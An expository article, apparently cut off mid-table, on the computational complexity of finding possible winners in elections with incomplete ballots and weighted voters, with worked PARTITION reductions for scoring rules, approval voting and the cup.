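# Possible winners in elections with incomplete ballots and weighted voters: how hard they are to find

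## Incomplete ballots, weighted voters and the question of who can still win

The possible winner problem is to decide whether a given candidate can still win an election with incomplete ballots if the missing preferences turn out favourably. It belongs to computational social choice, which uses computer science to study voting rules. When every voter counts the same and the number of candidates is fixed, a computer can solve the problem quickly. When voters carry different weights, the problem is NP-complete for nearly every common voting rule, and for several of those rules this is true even with three candidates. Nobody has found a method that solves an NP-complete problem quickly on every input.

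### A small election with gaps

A complete ballot ranks all the candidates from first to last. A partial ballot fixes the order of some pairs and leaves the others open. It is a strict partial order, meaning that no candidate stands above itself, and if a stands above b and b above c, then a stands above c. A blank ballot fixes no pairs. A completion of the election gives each voter a complete ballot that agrees with their partial one. Each voter has a whole-number weight, and a voter of weight 3 counts as three voters with identical ballots.

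Take three candidates, a, b and c, and three voters:

- Voter 1, with weight 3, ranks a over b over c.
- Voter 2, with weight 2, prefers b to a and has said nothing about c.
- Voter 3, with weight 2, puts c first and has not compared a with b.

Voter 2 can still place c in any of the three positions, and voter 3 can order a and b either way, so the election has 3 × 2 = 6 completions. The table lists them, with abc short for "a over b over c". Under plurality, first place earns one point and the other places earn none. Under Borda with three candidates, first, second and third place earn 2, 1 and 0 points. Both rules multiply a ballot's points by the voter's weight, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

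| Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Plurality totals (a, b, c) | Plurality winner | Borda totals (a, b, c) | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bac | cab | 3, 2, 2 | a | 10, 7, 4 | a |
| bac | cba | 3, 2, 2 | a | 8, 9, 4 | b |
| bca | cab | 3, 2, 2 | a | 8, 7, 6 | a |
| bca | cba | 3, 2, 2 | a | 6, 9, 6 | b |
| cba | cab | 3, 0, 4 | c | 8, 5, 8 | a and c |
| cba | cba | 3, 0, 4 | c | 6, 7, 8 | c |

A possible winner is a candidate who wins in at least one completion, and a necessary winner is one who wins in all of them. Under plurality, a and c are possible winners here, but b is not. Under Borda, all three are. There is no necessary winner under either rule.

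The fifth row contains a tie, so its result depends on whether a winner may share first place (a co-winner) or must hold it alone (a sole winner). If the three voters above all had weight 1, the first four completions would be three-way ties under plurality, with one point each, and c would win the last two with two points. Candidate b would then be a possible co-winner but not a possible sole winner, and c would be a necessary co-winner but not a necessary sole winner. The choice of definition can also determine how hard the problem is. For plurality with runoff and equal weights, Xia and Conitzer, in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, found the co-winner version easy and the sole-winner version NP-complete. Some papers assume an odd total weight to avoid ties. That works for contests between two candidates, but a and c tie in the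 table even though the total weight is 7.

### Where gaps and weights come from

*Voting procedures with incomplete preferences* (Konczak and Lang, 2005) lists several situations that produce partial ballots. Some voters may not have voted yet, or new candidates may enter after everybody has ranked the old ones. A voter may also leave a comparison open, or may have described their preferences in a compact language that determines only part of the ranking. Lang's 2020 survey, *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge*, adds ballots that list only a voter's top few choices, and polls for a meeting date in which answers arrive over several days. Ballots may also be incomplete because voters want privacy or because ranking a long list is tedious.

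A gap can mean either that the voter has a full ranking that nobody has learned yet, or that the voter declines to compare the two candidates. Konczak and Lang considered the method of going through all completions better suited to the first case, because one of the completions is then the voter's actual ranking.

That case matters most in preference elicitation, the practice of asking voters a few questions at a time and stopping once the result is certain. Konczak and Lang showed that the questioning can stop exactly when the possible winners and the necessary winners are the same candidates. Suppose voter 2 above now says they prefer b to c. Only the first four rows of the table remain possible. Under plurality, a has won and no more questions are needed. Under Borda, the result depends only on whether voter 3 prefers a to b, so there is no need to ask voter 2 to compare a and c.

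Weights are less common in elections among individuals, but Walsh (2007), in *Uncertainty in preference elicitation and aggregation*, gives shareholder meetings and elected assemblies as examples. In *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang explain that a weight can also represent a voter's share in a company, seniority, the population of the state a delegate represents, or the size of a parliamentary party that votes as a bloc. Fractional weights don't change the problem, because multiplying them all by a common denominator makes them whole numbers.

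### What "hard" means

Six completions fit in a table, but twenty blank ballots over three candidates have 6²⁰ completions, about 3.7 quadrillion, which is too many to list. The question is whether some method can always determine who can still win without listing every completion.

In complexity theory, the class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the difference with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds.

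The possible winner problem is in NP whenever the voting rule itself is fast to apply, because anyone can quickly check a completion of the ballots in which the candidate wins. To verify that c can win the Borda election above, a reader only needs to confirm that the last row of the table respects both partial ballots and add up the points. Conitzer and colleagues note that some voting rules have winners that are hard to compute even from complete ballots, but only when there are many candidates.

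For necessary winners, by contrast, one completion in which the candidate loses proves that the answer is "no". Problems whose "no" answers have quickly checkable evidence form the class coNP.

A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. If problem A reduces to problem B, we can solve A quickly by translating it into B and running any fast method for B, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest problems in coNP in the same sense. To prove that a voting problem is NP-hard, it is enough to reduce one known NP-complete problem to it. An easy mistake is to reduce the voting problem to the known one instead, which does not prove that the voting problem is hard.

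All these labels describe the worst case. An NP-complete voting problem can still be solved quickly for most real elections, as Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2010) note about their own results in *Incompleteness and incomparability in preference aggregation*.

The labels also rest on the assumption that P ≠ NP, as does every claim that a voting problem is hard. If P were equal to NP, every NP-complete and coNP-complete problem would have a polynomial algorithm. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has published a proof. According to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a 3 December post on the blog Computational Complexity, P versus NP is now the biggest open problem in all of mathematics. Ten days before the post, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson,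 2026) explains that researchers had regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The proofs leave P versus NP itself open.

### Why two candidates are easy

With two candidates, a and b, and majority rule, each ballot ranks a over b, ranks b over a, or is blank. We can find out whether a can win without searching through the possible completions, by giving every blank ballot to a and adding up the weights. An extra vote for a never hurts a, so if a loses this count, a loses in every completion. Weights make the addition slightly longer but don't otherwise make the problem harder. For example, if one voter of weight 3 has chosen b and two voters of weight 2 each have yet to vote, a can win by 4 to 3.

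With three candidates, putting the favourite first is no longer enough to complete a ballot, because it leaves open who comes second. In the last two rows of the table, voters 2 and 3 both put c first. The rows differ only in whether voter 3 places a or b second, and under Borda that decides whether c ties or wins alone. Placing one rival second helps c against the other rival but gives points to the one in second place. When the ballots also have different weights, dividing those points evenly between the rivals becomes a known arithmetic problem.

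### PARTITION

PARTITION is the problem of splitting a collection of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Write the numbers as k1, ..., kn and their total as 2K; each group must then add up to K. Two instances are worth remembering:

- {1, 2, 3} has total 6, so K = 3. It splits, with 3 on one side and 1 + 2 on the other.
- {1, 1, 4} also has total 6 and K = 3. It does not split, because the 4 is already too large for either side.

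PARTITION is the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. This is easy for three numbers, but there are more than half a quintillion ways to divide sixty. The problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because a proposed split can be written down and checked by adding up each group. The hardness depends on the numbers having many digits, which affects how large voters' weights must be for the hardness to carry over to elections.

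The usual reduction from PARTITION to an election gives each number ki its own voter, who has an incomplete ballot and a weight proportional to ki. A few other voters have complete ballots, with weights set so that the chosen candidate needs two kinds of help from the incomplete ballots, such as help against each of two rivals. Each kind requires at least half of the incomplete weight, and no single ballot can provide both. The candidate can therefore win only if the numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums.

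A proof along these lines has two parts. The first starts from a split and fills in the ballots so that the candidate wins. The second starts from any winning completion and derives a split from it. The second part usually takes more care, since it must rule out wins from any other way of filling in the ballots. If the complete ballots depend only on K, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 1, 4} give elections that differ only in the weights of the incomplete ballots, but the candidate can win only one of them.

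### Blank ballots and manipulation

Much of the hardness of finding possible winners comes from an older question about strategic voting. The question is whether a group of voters who know how everybody else has voted can make a given candidate win by submitting whatever rankings they like. When voters have weights, this is called the weighted coalitional manipulation problem.

The group's problem can be written as an election with incomplete ballots, in which the outsiders' ballots are complete and the group's are blank. The group can elect its candidate if and only if that candidate is a possible winner. Konczak and Lang pointed out this connection in 2005, but the condition they printed is too strong because it requires the candidate to be the only possible winner. If the electorate is a single voter with a blank ballot, for example, that voter can elect anybody, so every candidate is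 a possible winner. Lang's survey states the equivalence correctly. Both problems must also treat ties the same way. If the group insists on an outright victory, its candidate must be a possible sole winner.

The possible winner problem is at least as hard as the manipulation problem, because every instance of manipulation is also a possible winner instance in which the manipulators' ballots are blank. A fast algorithm for all kinds of partial ballots would therefore solve the manipulation problem quickly too.

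Manipulation can be easy to compute for a rule whose possible winner problem is hard. An algorithm for manipulation may depend on the group being free to cast any ballots, and fixing some pairs in advance removes that freedom. One example is the cup rule, in which candidates meet in a knockout tournament of pairwise majority votes. Pini and colleagues report that weighted coalitional manipulation of the cup takes only polynomial time, but they prove that the possible winner problem for the same rule is NP-complete with three candidates. Their proof uses voters who have fixed only a over c. A voter with a blank ballot could rank b above a and c above b, but these voters can do at most one of the two, because both together would put c above a.

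### From the first definitions to three candidates

Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2002 that weighted coalitional manipulation can be hard with only a few candidates. When Konczak and Lang introduced possible and necessary winners three years later, they set that result aside in a footnote because their voters had no weights. Their main finding was what looked like a fast test for possible winners under scoring rules, the family that includes plurality and Borda. The test compares the highest total a candidate can reach with the lowest total each rival can reach.

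This test can give the wrong answer, even in a plurality election with four voters of equal weight. Suppose three voters rank a, b and c first, respectively, and the fourth has said only that c comes last. The best total for c is 1, and the lowest total for a and for b is also 1, so c passes the test. But the fourth voter has to put either a or b first, and that candidate will finish with 2. The test fails because a and b can each finish with 1, but not in the same completion. A better algorithm easily fixes this for plurality, but Xia and Conitzer proved that under Borda, deciding whether a candidate can still win is NP-complete even with equal weights, once the number of candidates may grow.

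In 2007, Pini, Rossi and colleagues extended the study of possible winners to weighted voters in *Incompleteness and Incomparability in Preference Aggregation*. A 2002 result had shown that manipulation by weighted voters is NP-complete for Borda, Copeland, maximin and single transferable vote, and they used it to show that finding possible winners under these rules is NP-hard. They also proved that, for single transferable vote, finding possible and necessary winners is hard even without weights when the number of candidates is not fixed. The longer journal version, printed in 2011, added a hardness proof for the cup. It used a direct reduction from PARTITION because hardness for the cup could not be derived from manipulation.

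Walsh, one of the co-authors, asked in the same year how many candidates it takes to make these problems hard. Walsh's answer was that with weighted votes and three or more candidates, the possible winner problem is NP-complete and the necessary winner problem is coNP-complete. The proof covers only single transferable vote and plurality with runoff, although the result as worded seems to apply to every voting rule. Under those two rules, it was already known to be hard both to make a candidate win and to make one lose. For possible winners, Walsh lists more rules, again using results on manipulation: three candidates are enough to make the problem hard under Borda, veto, single transferable vote and plurality with runoff, and four are enough under Copeland and maximin.

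## Scoring rules: Borda, veto and plurality with three candidates

A scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each place on the ballot. With three candidates, the points are (2, 1, 0) for Borda, (1, 0, 0) for plurality and (1, 1, 0) for veto. Under veto, every candidate except the one in last place gets a point, so each voter in effect votes against one candidate.

Different numbers can describe the same rule. Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2005), in *Dichotomy for Voting Systems*, point out that adding the same amount to every place raises all the totals equally, and that multiplying every place by the same positive number multiplies all the totals by that number. Neither step changes who wins. Borda, for example, is sometimes written as (3, 2, 1) instead of (2, 1, 0). We can therefore always set last place to 0. Three-candidate rules then differ only in how much second place earns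 compared with first: nothing under plurality, half as much under Borda, and just as much under veto.

In each reduction below, every number ki has its own incomplete ballot, which has to give points to one of two rivals, a and b. The complete ballots are set so that the chosen candidate, p, wins only if each rival gets exactly half of these points. The examples again use two sets with K = 3: {1, 2, 3}, which can be split into two parts with equal sums, and {1, 1, 4}, which can't.

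### Borda

The Borda reduction comes from Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*. Their election consists of:

- a complete ballot of weight 6K − 1 that ranks a over b over p,
- a complete ballot of weight 6K − 1 that ranks b over a over p,
- a blank ballot of weight 6ki for each number ki.

For K = 3, each complete ballot has weight 17. The blank ballots have weights 6, 12 and 18 for {1, 2, 3}, and 6, 6 and 24 for {1, 1, 4}. Their total is 36 in both cases.

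Moving p up a ballot adds to p's total and can't add to a rival's, so the best completions for p put p first on every blank ballot. That gives p 2 × 36 = 72 points. The complete ballots give p nothing and give each rival 2 × 17 + 17 = 51. The only remaining choice is whether a or b comes second on each blank ballot and earns points equal to its weight. The table lists every way to divide these 36 points in steps of 6.

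| Weight of blank ballots with a second | Total for a | Total for b | Total for p | Available with {1, 2, 3}? | Available with {1, 1, 4}? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 87 | 72 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 57 | 81 | 72 | yes | yes |
| 12 | 63 | 75 | 72 | yes | yes |
| 18 | 69 | 69 | 72 | yes | no |
| 24 | 75 | 63 | 72 | yes | yes |
| 30 | 81 | 57 | 72 | yes | yes |
| 36 | 87 | 51 | 72 | yes | yes |

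The two elections differ only in the one row where p wins. With {1, 2, 3}, this happens when candidate a is second on the ballot of weight 18 and candidate b is second on the other two. With {1, 1, 4}, whichever rival is second on the ballot of weight 24 gets at least 75 points, so p cannot win.

The general proof follows the same steps. If the numbers split, the ballots of one group can rank candidate a second and those of the other can rank candidate b second. Then p has 24K points, and each rival has 18K − 3 from the complete ballots plus 6K from the blank ones, or 24K − 3 in total, so p wins.

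Conversely, suppose that p wins outright in some completion. Moving p to the top of every blank ballot keeps p the winner and gives p 24K points. Each rival starts with 18K − 3 points, so it can gain at most 6K + 2 more. The blank ballots with a in second place therefore have a total weight of at most 6K + 2. Each weight is six times the corresponding number, so these numbers add up to at most K + 1/3, and therefore at most K, since they are whole numbers. The same holds for b. All the numbers add up to 2K, so each group adds up to exactly K.

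### Ties and heavy voters

The factor of 6 and the −1 are there because of ties. Conitzer and Sandholm assumed that ties go against the manipulators, which is equivalent to requiring a sole winner, as Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2009) explain in *Algorithms for the coalitional manipulation problem*. If the complete ballots had weight 6K, an even split would produce a three-way tie at 24K points. Subtracting 1 from each weight leaves both rivals three points behind p.

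This three-point gap is too small for p to win after an uneven split. Every blank ballot's weight is a multiple of 6, so an uneven split gives one rival at least six points more than an even split would, and that rival finishes at least three points ahead of p. Therefore p can never be tied for first place when p has 24K points, and the same reduction proves the problem hard for both co-winners and sole winners.

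If we only care about co-winners, we can use smaller weights of K for each complete ballot and ki for each blank one. With {1, 2, 3}, the complete ballots have weight 3 and give each rival 9 points. An even split adds 3 points to each rival, so all three candidates finish with 12. With {1, 1, 4}, one rival gets at least 9 + 4 = 13 points, while p can get at most 12.

The original proof also made a small technical error by using 6K − 1 separate voters of weight 1 in place of each heavy voter. Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra pointed out in a footnote that this makes the reduction too slow. The numbers in PARTITION are written in digits, so K could easily have thirty digits, and there would be too many ballots to write out one by one. A single ballot with a thirty-one-digit weight takes only one line. Using heavy voters repairs the proof, and all the reductions in this section use them.

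### Veto

Under veto, every ballot gives a point to each candidate except the one in last place, so the winner is the candidate with the fewest last places, counted by weight. These last places, called vetoes, are easier to count than points.

The reduction needs only one complete ballot, which has weight 2K − 1 and ranks p last, with a and b in either order. Each number ki again has a blank ballot, now of weight 2ki, and the blank ballots weigh 4K in total.

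Candidate p starts with 2K − 1 vetoes and the rivals start with none. For p to win or tie, each rival needs at least 2K − 1 vetoes from the blank ballots, and because the weights of those ballots are all even, each needs at least 2K. Together the two rivals need all 4K, so no blank ballot can veto p, and the ballots that veto a must weigh exactly as much as those that veto b. Halving these weights gives an equal split of the original numbers. Conversely, an equal split gives each rival 2K vetoes, one more than p has, so p wins alone.

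For {1, 2, 3}, p has 5 vetoes and the blank ballots weigh 2, 4 and 6. If the ballot of weight 6 vetoes a and the other two veto b, p beats each rival by 12 points to 11. For {1, 1, 4}, the blank ballots weigh 2, 2 and 8. If the heaviest ballot vetoes a, the other two can give b at most 4 vetoes, fewer than p's 5, and b still beats p by 13 points to 12.

Under both Borda and veto, p's supporters should put p first, but they still have to work out how to split the unavoidable points between p's two rivals.

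### Rules between plurality and veto

Conitzer and colleagues found one construction that covers every three-candidate scoring rule except plurality. Suppose first place earns f points, second place s and last place 0. The blank ballots have weights ki, which sum to 2K. If all of them put p first, p gets 2fK points, and splitting second place evenly by weight gives each of the two rivals sK points. For a tie, the complete ballots should therefore give each rival the difference, (2f − s)K.

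The construction uses two complete ballots of equal weight, one ranking a over b over p and the other b over a over p. Together they give each rival f + s points per unit of weight, so each ballot should have weight (2f − s)K / (f + s). Since this may be a fraction, multiplying every weight in the election by f + s gives whole weights of (2f − s)K for each complete ballot and (f + s)ki for the blank ones. Subtracting 1 from the weight of each complete ballot then makes p win outright after an even split.

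An even split now leaves each rival f + s points behind p. An uneven split gives one of them at least s(f + s) more points, which is enough to overtake p if s is at least 2. When s is 1, we can double all the points first. Borda then becomes (4, 2, 0), which gives the weights 6K − 1 and 6ki. Veto becomes (2, 2, 0), which gives two complete ballots of weight 2K − 1 each and blank ballots of weight 4ki. The two complete ballots have the same effect under veto, so we can merge them into one of weight 4K − 2. Halving all the weights then produces the veto election above.

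The same construction also works for scoring rules that have no name. For example, under the rule (3, 2, 0) with the numbers {1, 2, 3}, the complete ballots have weight 11 and the blank ones have weights 5, 10 and 15. After an even split, p has 90 points and each rival has 85. With {1, 1, 4}, one rival gets at least 95.

Conitzer and colleagues proved the results for Borda and veto before they found this general version. They note that two other groups discovered it independently: Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, and Procaccia and Rosenschein.

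The construction fails only when s = 0. Second place then earns no points, so a ballot that ranks p first leaves none to divide between the two rivals.

### Plurality

Weighted manipulation is easy under plurality with any number of candidates. The manipulators all rank their preferred candidate p first and count the points. If p doesn't win, no other ballots they could cast would make p win. This method works no matter how large the weights are.

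With partial ballots, though, a voter may have ruled out putting p first. Suppose that for each number ki, there is a voter of weight ki who prefers both a and b to p but hasn't compared a with b. One more voter, of weight K, has a complete ballot with p first. Then p has K points in every completion, and the incomplete ballots give 2K points to a and b together. If one rival gets fewer than K, the other gets more than K and beats p. So p is a possible co-winner exactly when the numbers can be split into two groups that each sum to K.

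With weights {1, 2, 3}, p has 3 points. If the voter of weight 3 puts a first and the other two put b first, all three candidates tie with 3 points. With weights {1, 1, 4}, whichever rival the voter of weight 4 puts first has more points than p.

For sole winners, p's own voter has weight K + 1 instead of K. Then p wins alone exactly when both rivals have at most K points, which again requires an even split. One election covers both definitions if the weights of the incomplete ballots are doubled to 2ki and p's voter has weight 2K + 1. With original weights {1, 2, 3}, p can then win by 7 points to 6 and 6, but with {1, 1, 4}, p can do no better than lose by 8 to 7.

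Finding possible winners under plurality is therefore NP-complete with weighted voters and three candidates, even though manipulation is easy. Partial ballots make the problem harder than blank ones do, although they contain more information. The best way to complete a blank ballot for p is to put p first. But if a voter has already ranked someone above p, the vote must go to one of the two rivals, and such votes must be divided so that neither rival gets too many.

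The reduction still works if all we know about each incomplete ballot is that the voter prefers a to p. Such a voter can rank the three candidates in three ways, and p is first in none of them.

Deciding whether p can win remains NP-complete even when the ballots are nearly complete. In the version with p last, each incomplete ballot leaves only the comparison between a and b open. The same is true of Borda and veto if we change the blank ballots to put p first, because the best completions put p there anyway. In each case, p's position on every ballot and p's final total are known.

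This result was missing from the early lists. Walsh derived the list of hard rules from results about manipulation, which is easy under plurality, so plurality isn't on it. As late as 2012, Baumeister, Roos and colleagues wrote in *The Possible Winner Problem with Uncertain Weights* that little had been known about possible winners with weights.

*Possible and Necessary Winner Problem in Social Polls* (Gaspers, Naroditskiy and colleagues, 2013) studies a related problem in polls on social networks, where people with known preferences vote one after another in an unknown order. Each voter has a favourite and a few other acceptable candidates. If more than half of the friends who have already voted chose the same acceptable candidate, the voter copies them, and otherwise votes for the favourite. Under plurality with weighted voters, it is NP-complete to decide whether a candidate can win, even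 when the number of candidates is fixed and the network consists of short, separate chains of friends. Without weights, the question is easy on such networks.

Shachnai, Shavitt and Wiese (2025) give the reduction with p last in *Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information*, for voters whose exact position on a left-right line is unknown. They also note that it extends to any number of candidates, as long as the additional ones are too far away for any voter to rank them first.

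### More than three candidates

Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra proved a dichotomy theorem for scoring rules with any number of candidates. Weighted manipulation is easy if all the places below first earn the same number of points, and NP-complete otherwise. This holds whether the goal is to make a candidate a co-winner or the sole winner.

The easy class contains only two kinds of rule. In the first, every place gets the same points, so all the candidates always tie. In the second, only first place differs, as in (3, 1, 1, 1), and subtracting 1 from each score and dividing by 2 gives plurality. Every other scoring rule is in the hard class. Shachnai and colleagues mention the Eurovision Song Contest, whose points run 12, 10, 8, 7 and so on down to 1 and then 0, and the vote for the NBA's most valuable player, which awards 10, 7, 5, 3 and 1. Both would be hard to manipulate if the voters had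 weights. Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra called what makes a rule hard "diversity of dislike", meaning that a ballot has to distinguish between the candidates the voter does not want to win.

The proof builds on the three-candidate reduction. The incomplete ballots are blank, a and b are still the rivals, and each of their totals must again stay below p's. But having more candidates creates two new problems.

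If a rule has several places that earn no points, a supporter of p could put both a and b in them, and neither would gain. To prevent this, the proof adds more rivals, c1, c2, ..., one fewer than the number of zero-point places. Each c starts so close to p's highest possible total that points from even one blank ballot would carry it past p. For p to win, every blank ballot must therefore put all the c's in zero-point places. That leaves only one such place for a and b, so at least one of them gets points.

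The rule known as 2-approval gives a small example. It awards one point to each of the top two places, so with four candidates it is (1, 1, 0, 0). Two places earn nothing, and the election needs one extra rival, c. For co-winners the following ballots are enough:

- a complete ballot of weight K with c and a in the top two places,
- a complete ballot of weight K with c and b in the top two places,
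- a blank ballot of weight ki for each number ki.

The complete ballots give c 2K points and a and b K points each. The blank ballots can give p at most 2K points, if p is in the top two on all of them. Since c already has 2K points, it would overtake p by taking the other top-two place on any of these ballots. That place must therefore go to a or b each time, and neither can gain more than K points. With weights {1, 2, 3}, an even split brings all four candidates to 6 points. With weights {1, 1, 4}, if the ballot of weight 4 supports p, it also gives 4 points to a, b or c, and that candidate finishes with at least 7. If it doesn't support p, p gets at most 2 points, fewer than c's 6.

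The other new problem is that there may be places between first place and the last place that earns points. Under Borda with four candidates, the scores are (3, 2, 1, 0), so second place is one of these. The proof fills such places with padding candidates d1, d2 and so on. On a four-candidate Borda ballot, p comes first and d second, so the choice is again which rival, a or b, gets the last place that earns points.

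The padding candidates collect many points this way and could win the election. To prevent this, the proof adds further complete ballots that put the padding candidates at the bottom and rotate p, a, b and the c's through the top places, so that each of these gains the same number of points. The point differences between p and the rivals stay the same, while the padding candidates fall far behind.

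The theorem also covers rules such as Borda and veto when the number of candidates can vary. Such a rule is a family of scoring rules, one for each number of candidates. If at least one member of the family is in the hard class, manipulation is NP-complete for the family.

### Every scoring rule with weights

The dichotomy and the plurality reduction together settle the possible winner problem for every scoring rule with weighted voters and at least three candidates. If two places below first get different scores, weighted manipulation is NP-complete. Manipulation is the special case of the possible winner problem in which every incomplete ballot is blank, so finding possible winners is NP-hard too. If all places below first get the same score and first place gets more, the rule is equivalent to plurality, and the plurality reduction applies. When there are more than three candidates, every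 ballot in the reduction ranks the extra ones at the bottom, where they can't affect the result. The problem is in NP in both cases, so it is NP-complete.

| Points for the places on the ballot | Examples | Weighted manipulation | Possible winners with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All places earn the same | (1, 1, 1) | easy | easy |
| Only first place earns more | plurality, (3, 1, 1) | easy | NP-complete |
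| Places below first earn different amounts | Borda, veto, 2-approval with four candidates | NP-complete | NP-complete |

With weighted voters, the only easy rule is therefore the one under which all candidates always tie. With equal weights, plurality and veto are easy for any number of candidates. The other standard scoring rules are hard when the number of candidates is not fixed, according to the classification that Baumeister and Rothe completed in *Taking the Final Step to a Full Dichotomy of the Possible Winner* (2011).

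### Approval voting

Approval voting resembles 2-approval in that each approved candidate gets one point, but voters decide how many candidates to approve. It is not a scoring rule in the sense used here, because the number of points per ballot isn't fixed.

Walsh showed that possible winners are easy to find under approval voting, even with weighted voters. The method is to assume that every unknown ballot supports the candidate, then count the points. This works because a voter with a blank ballot can approve p and nobody else, so helping p never means helping a rival. If the blank ballots in the four-candidate election above may approve p alone, and the complete ballots stay the same, then p and c each have 6 points and a and b each have 3. Now p ties for first place even when the numbers can't be divided into two groups with equal sums, as with {1, 1, 4}.

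The same idea works for two related rules. In range voting, each voter scores every candidate within a given range, so the best completion for p gives p the highest score and everybody else the lowest. In cumulative voting, each voter distributes a number of points and can give them all to p.

The problem also stays easy for approval voting when voters have already decided about some candidates, provided that each remaining decision is independent of the others. Wherever a decision is still open, we approve p and disapprove of its rivals. A rival may already have too many approvals for p to catch up, but no remaining choice helps p against one rival while hurting it against another.

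The problem becomes hard again when the open decisions depend on each other. Suppose we know that each voter of weight ki disapproves of p and approves exactly one of a and b, and that another voter of weight K approves only p. This is equivalent to the plurality election, and p can tie for first place only if the numbers ki can be divided into two groups with equal sums. A similar dependence arises if voters have positions on a line and approve every candidate within a set distance. Moving a voter's uncertain position then changes several approvals at once. Shachnai and colleagues list this version of approval voting as NP-complete even when all voters have equal weight.

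## Rules based on pairwise majorities: cup, Copeland, maximin and others

The rules in this section compare candidates two at a time, whereas scoring rules add up points from each ballot. The margin of x over y is the total weight of the ballots that rank x above y, minus the total weight of those that rank y above x. If the margin is positive, x beats y.

Take the three voters from the first example again, with weights 3, 2 and 2, and suppose they complete their ballots as abc, bca and cab. Then a beats b by 5 to 2, b beats c by 5 to 2, and c beats a by 4 to 3. This is a majority cycle: each candidate beats one rival and loses to the other. The main pairwise rules treat it differently:

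- The cup is a knockout tournament of majority contests. A tree known as the agenda sets who meets whom. If a meets b and the winner meets c, then a wins the first contest and loses the second, so c wins the cup.
- Copeland gives a candidate one point for each rival they beat and a fixed part of a point, usually one half, for each tie. Here every candidate has one point, so all three share first place.
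- Maximin counts the support each candidate has in their worst contest. That is 3 for a (against c), 2 for b (against a) and 2 for c (against b), so a wins.
- Schulze's rule also counts indirect victories. A path from x to y is a chain of candidates leading from one to the other, and its strength is the smallest margin along the way. A candidate x wins if, for every y, the strongest path from x to y is at least as strong as the strongest path back. Here a reaches b directly and c through b, both with strength 3, and the paths back have strength 1. So a wins.
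- The Schwartz set contains every candidate who wins under at least one agenda. If no two candidates tie, these are the candidates who can reach every other through a chain of victories. Here the set contains all three.

*Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2013) lists Debian, Ubuntu and the Wikimedia Foundation among the organisations that use Schulze's rule.

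### Who can become the Condorcet winner

A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate in pairwise contests and is the only winner under all five rules. It is easy to determine which candidates can become Condorcet winners. Konczak and Lang showed this for voters of equal weight, and *Winner determination in voting trees with incomplete preferences and weighted votes* (Lang, Pini and colleagues, 2011) extended the proof to weighted voters.

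To test whether a candidate p can be the Condorcet winner, we can complete every ballot by placing p above each candidate whom the voter has not already ranked above p. This never contradicts the ballot, because if a voter ranks x above p and y above x, the voter also ranks y above p. The candidates who must stay above p can therefore form a block at the top, with p directly below them. This completion gives p the best possible margin against every rival at the same time. If p does not beat every rival in it, p is not the Condorcet winner in any completion.

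In the first example, b does best if voter 2 ranks b first and voter 3 votes cba. Then b beats a by 4 to 3 and c by 5 to 2. Candidates a and c also pass this test, so all three are possible winners under each of the five rules, although b cannot win under plurality.

The hard cases are those in which p can win but cannot be the Condorcet winner. Under the cup, p may need another candidate to eliminate an opponent p cannot beat. Under the other rules, p may need a majority cycle or a tie.

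### Why the cup is easy to manipulate

Suppose a meets b and the winner meets c. Three complete ballots read bac (weight 6), acb (weight 6) and abc (weight 1), and manipulators with a total weight of 12 want c to win. On the complete ballots, a leads c by 13, a leads b by 1, and b leads c by 1. Candidate a beats c by 1 even if all the manipulators rank c above a. But if they all vote cba, b beats a by 11 in the first contest, and c then beats b by 11.

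Conitzer and colleagues proved that the manipulators can always find such ballots quickly. Their algorithm works through the agenda from the first contests to the final and lists who can win each one. A candidate x can win a contest if two conditions hold:

- x can win their own side of the draw.
- The other side has a possible winner y whom x beats when every manipulator ranks x above y.

The manipulators then combine the ballots for the two sides into one by ranking every candidate on x's side above every candidate on y's side and keeping the order within each side. This cannot change the result of any earlier contest, because both opponents in an earlier contest come from the same side.

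With this method, all the manipulators can cast the same ballot. They then act like a single voter with their combined weight, so it doesn't matter how that weight is divided among them. PARTITION depends entirely on how a total is divided into parts, so it cannot be encoded in the votes of a coalition that can always vote as a bloc.

### The cup with partial ballots

Fixing one pair on each open ballot is enough to make the problem hard. In the proof by Lang and colleagues, a again meets b and the winner meets c. The election consists of:

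- a complete ballot of weight 1 that ranks c over b over a,
- a complete ballot of weight 2K − 1 that ranks c over a over b,
- a complete ballot of weight 2K − 1 that ranks b over c over a,
- for each number ki, a partial ballot of weight 2ki that fixes only a over c.

For K = 3, the complete ballots have weights 1, 5 and 5. The partial ballots have weights 2, 4 and 6 for {1, 2, 3}, and 2, 2 and 8 for {1, 1, 4}. Their total is 12 in both cases.

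| Contest | Margin on the complete ballots | Effect of the partial ballots | Result that c needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| c against a | c leads by 11 | all 12 go to a | none: a always beats c by 1 |
| b against a | b leads by 1 | open | b beats a |
| c against b | c leads by 1 | open | c beats b |

Since a beats c in every completion, c can win the cup only if b beats a in the first contest and c then beats b. Each of these wins requires support from at least half of the partial weight. If partial ballots of weight 6 rank b above a and the other 6 rank a above b, b keeps its lead of 1. Because all the partial weights are even, any smaller support for b is at most 4, and a then wins by at least 3. The same calculation applies to c against b.

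A voter who has fixed a over c can complete the ballot in three ways:

| Completed ballot | Ranks b above a? | Ranks c above b? |
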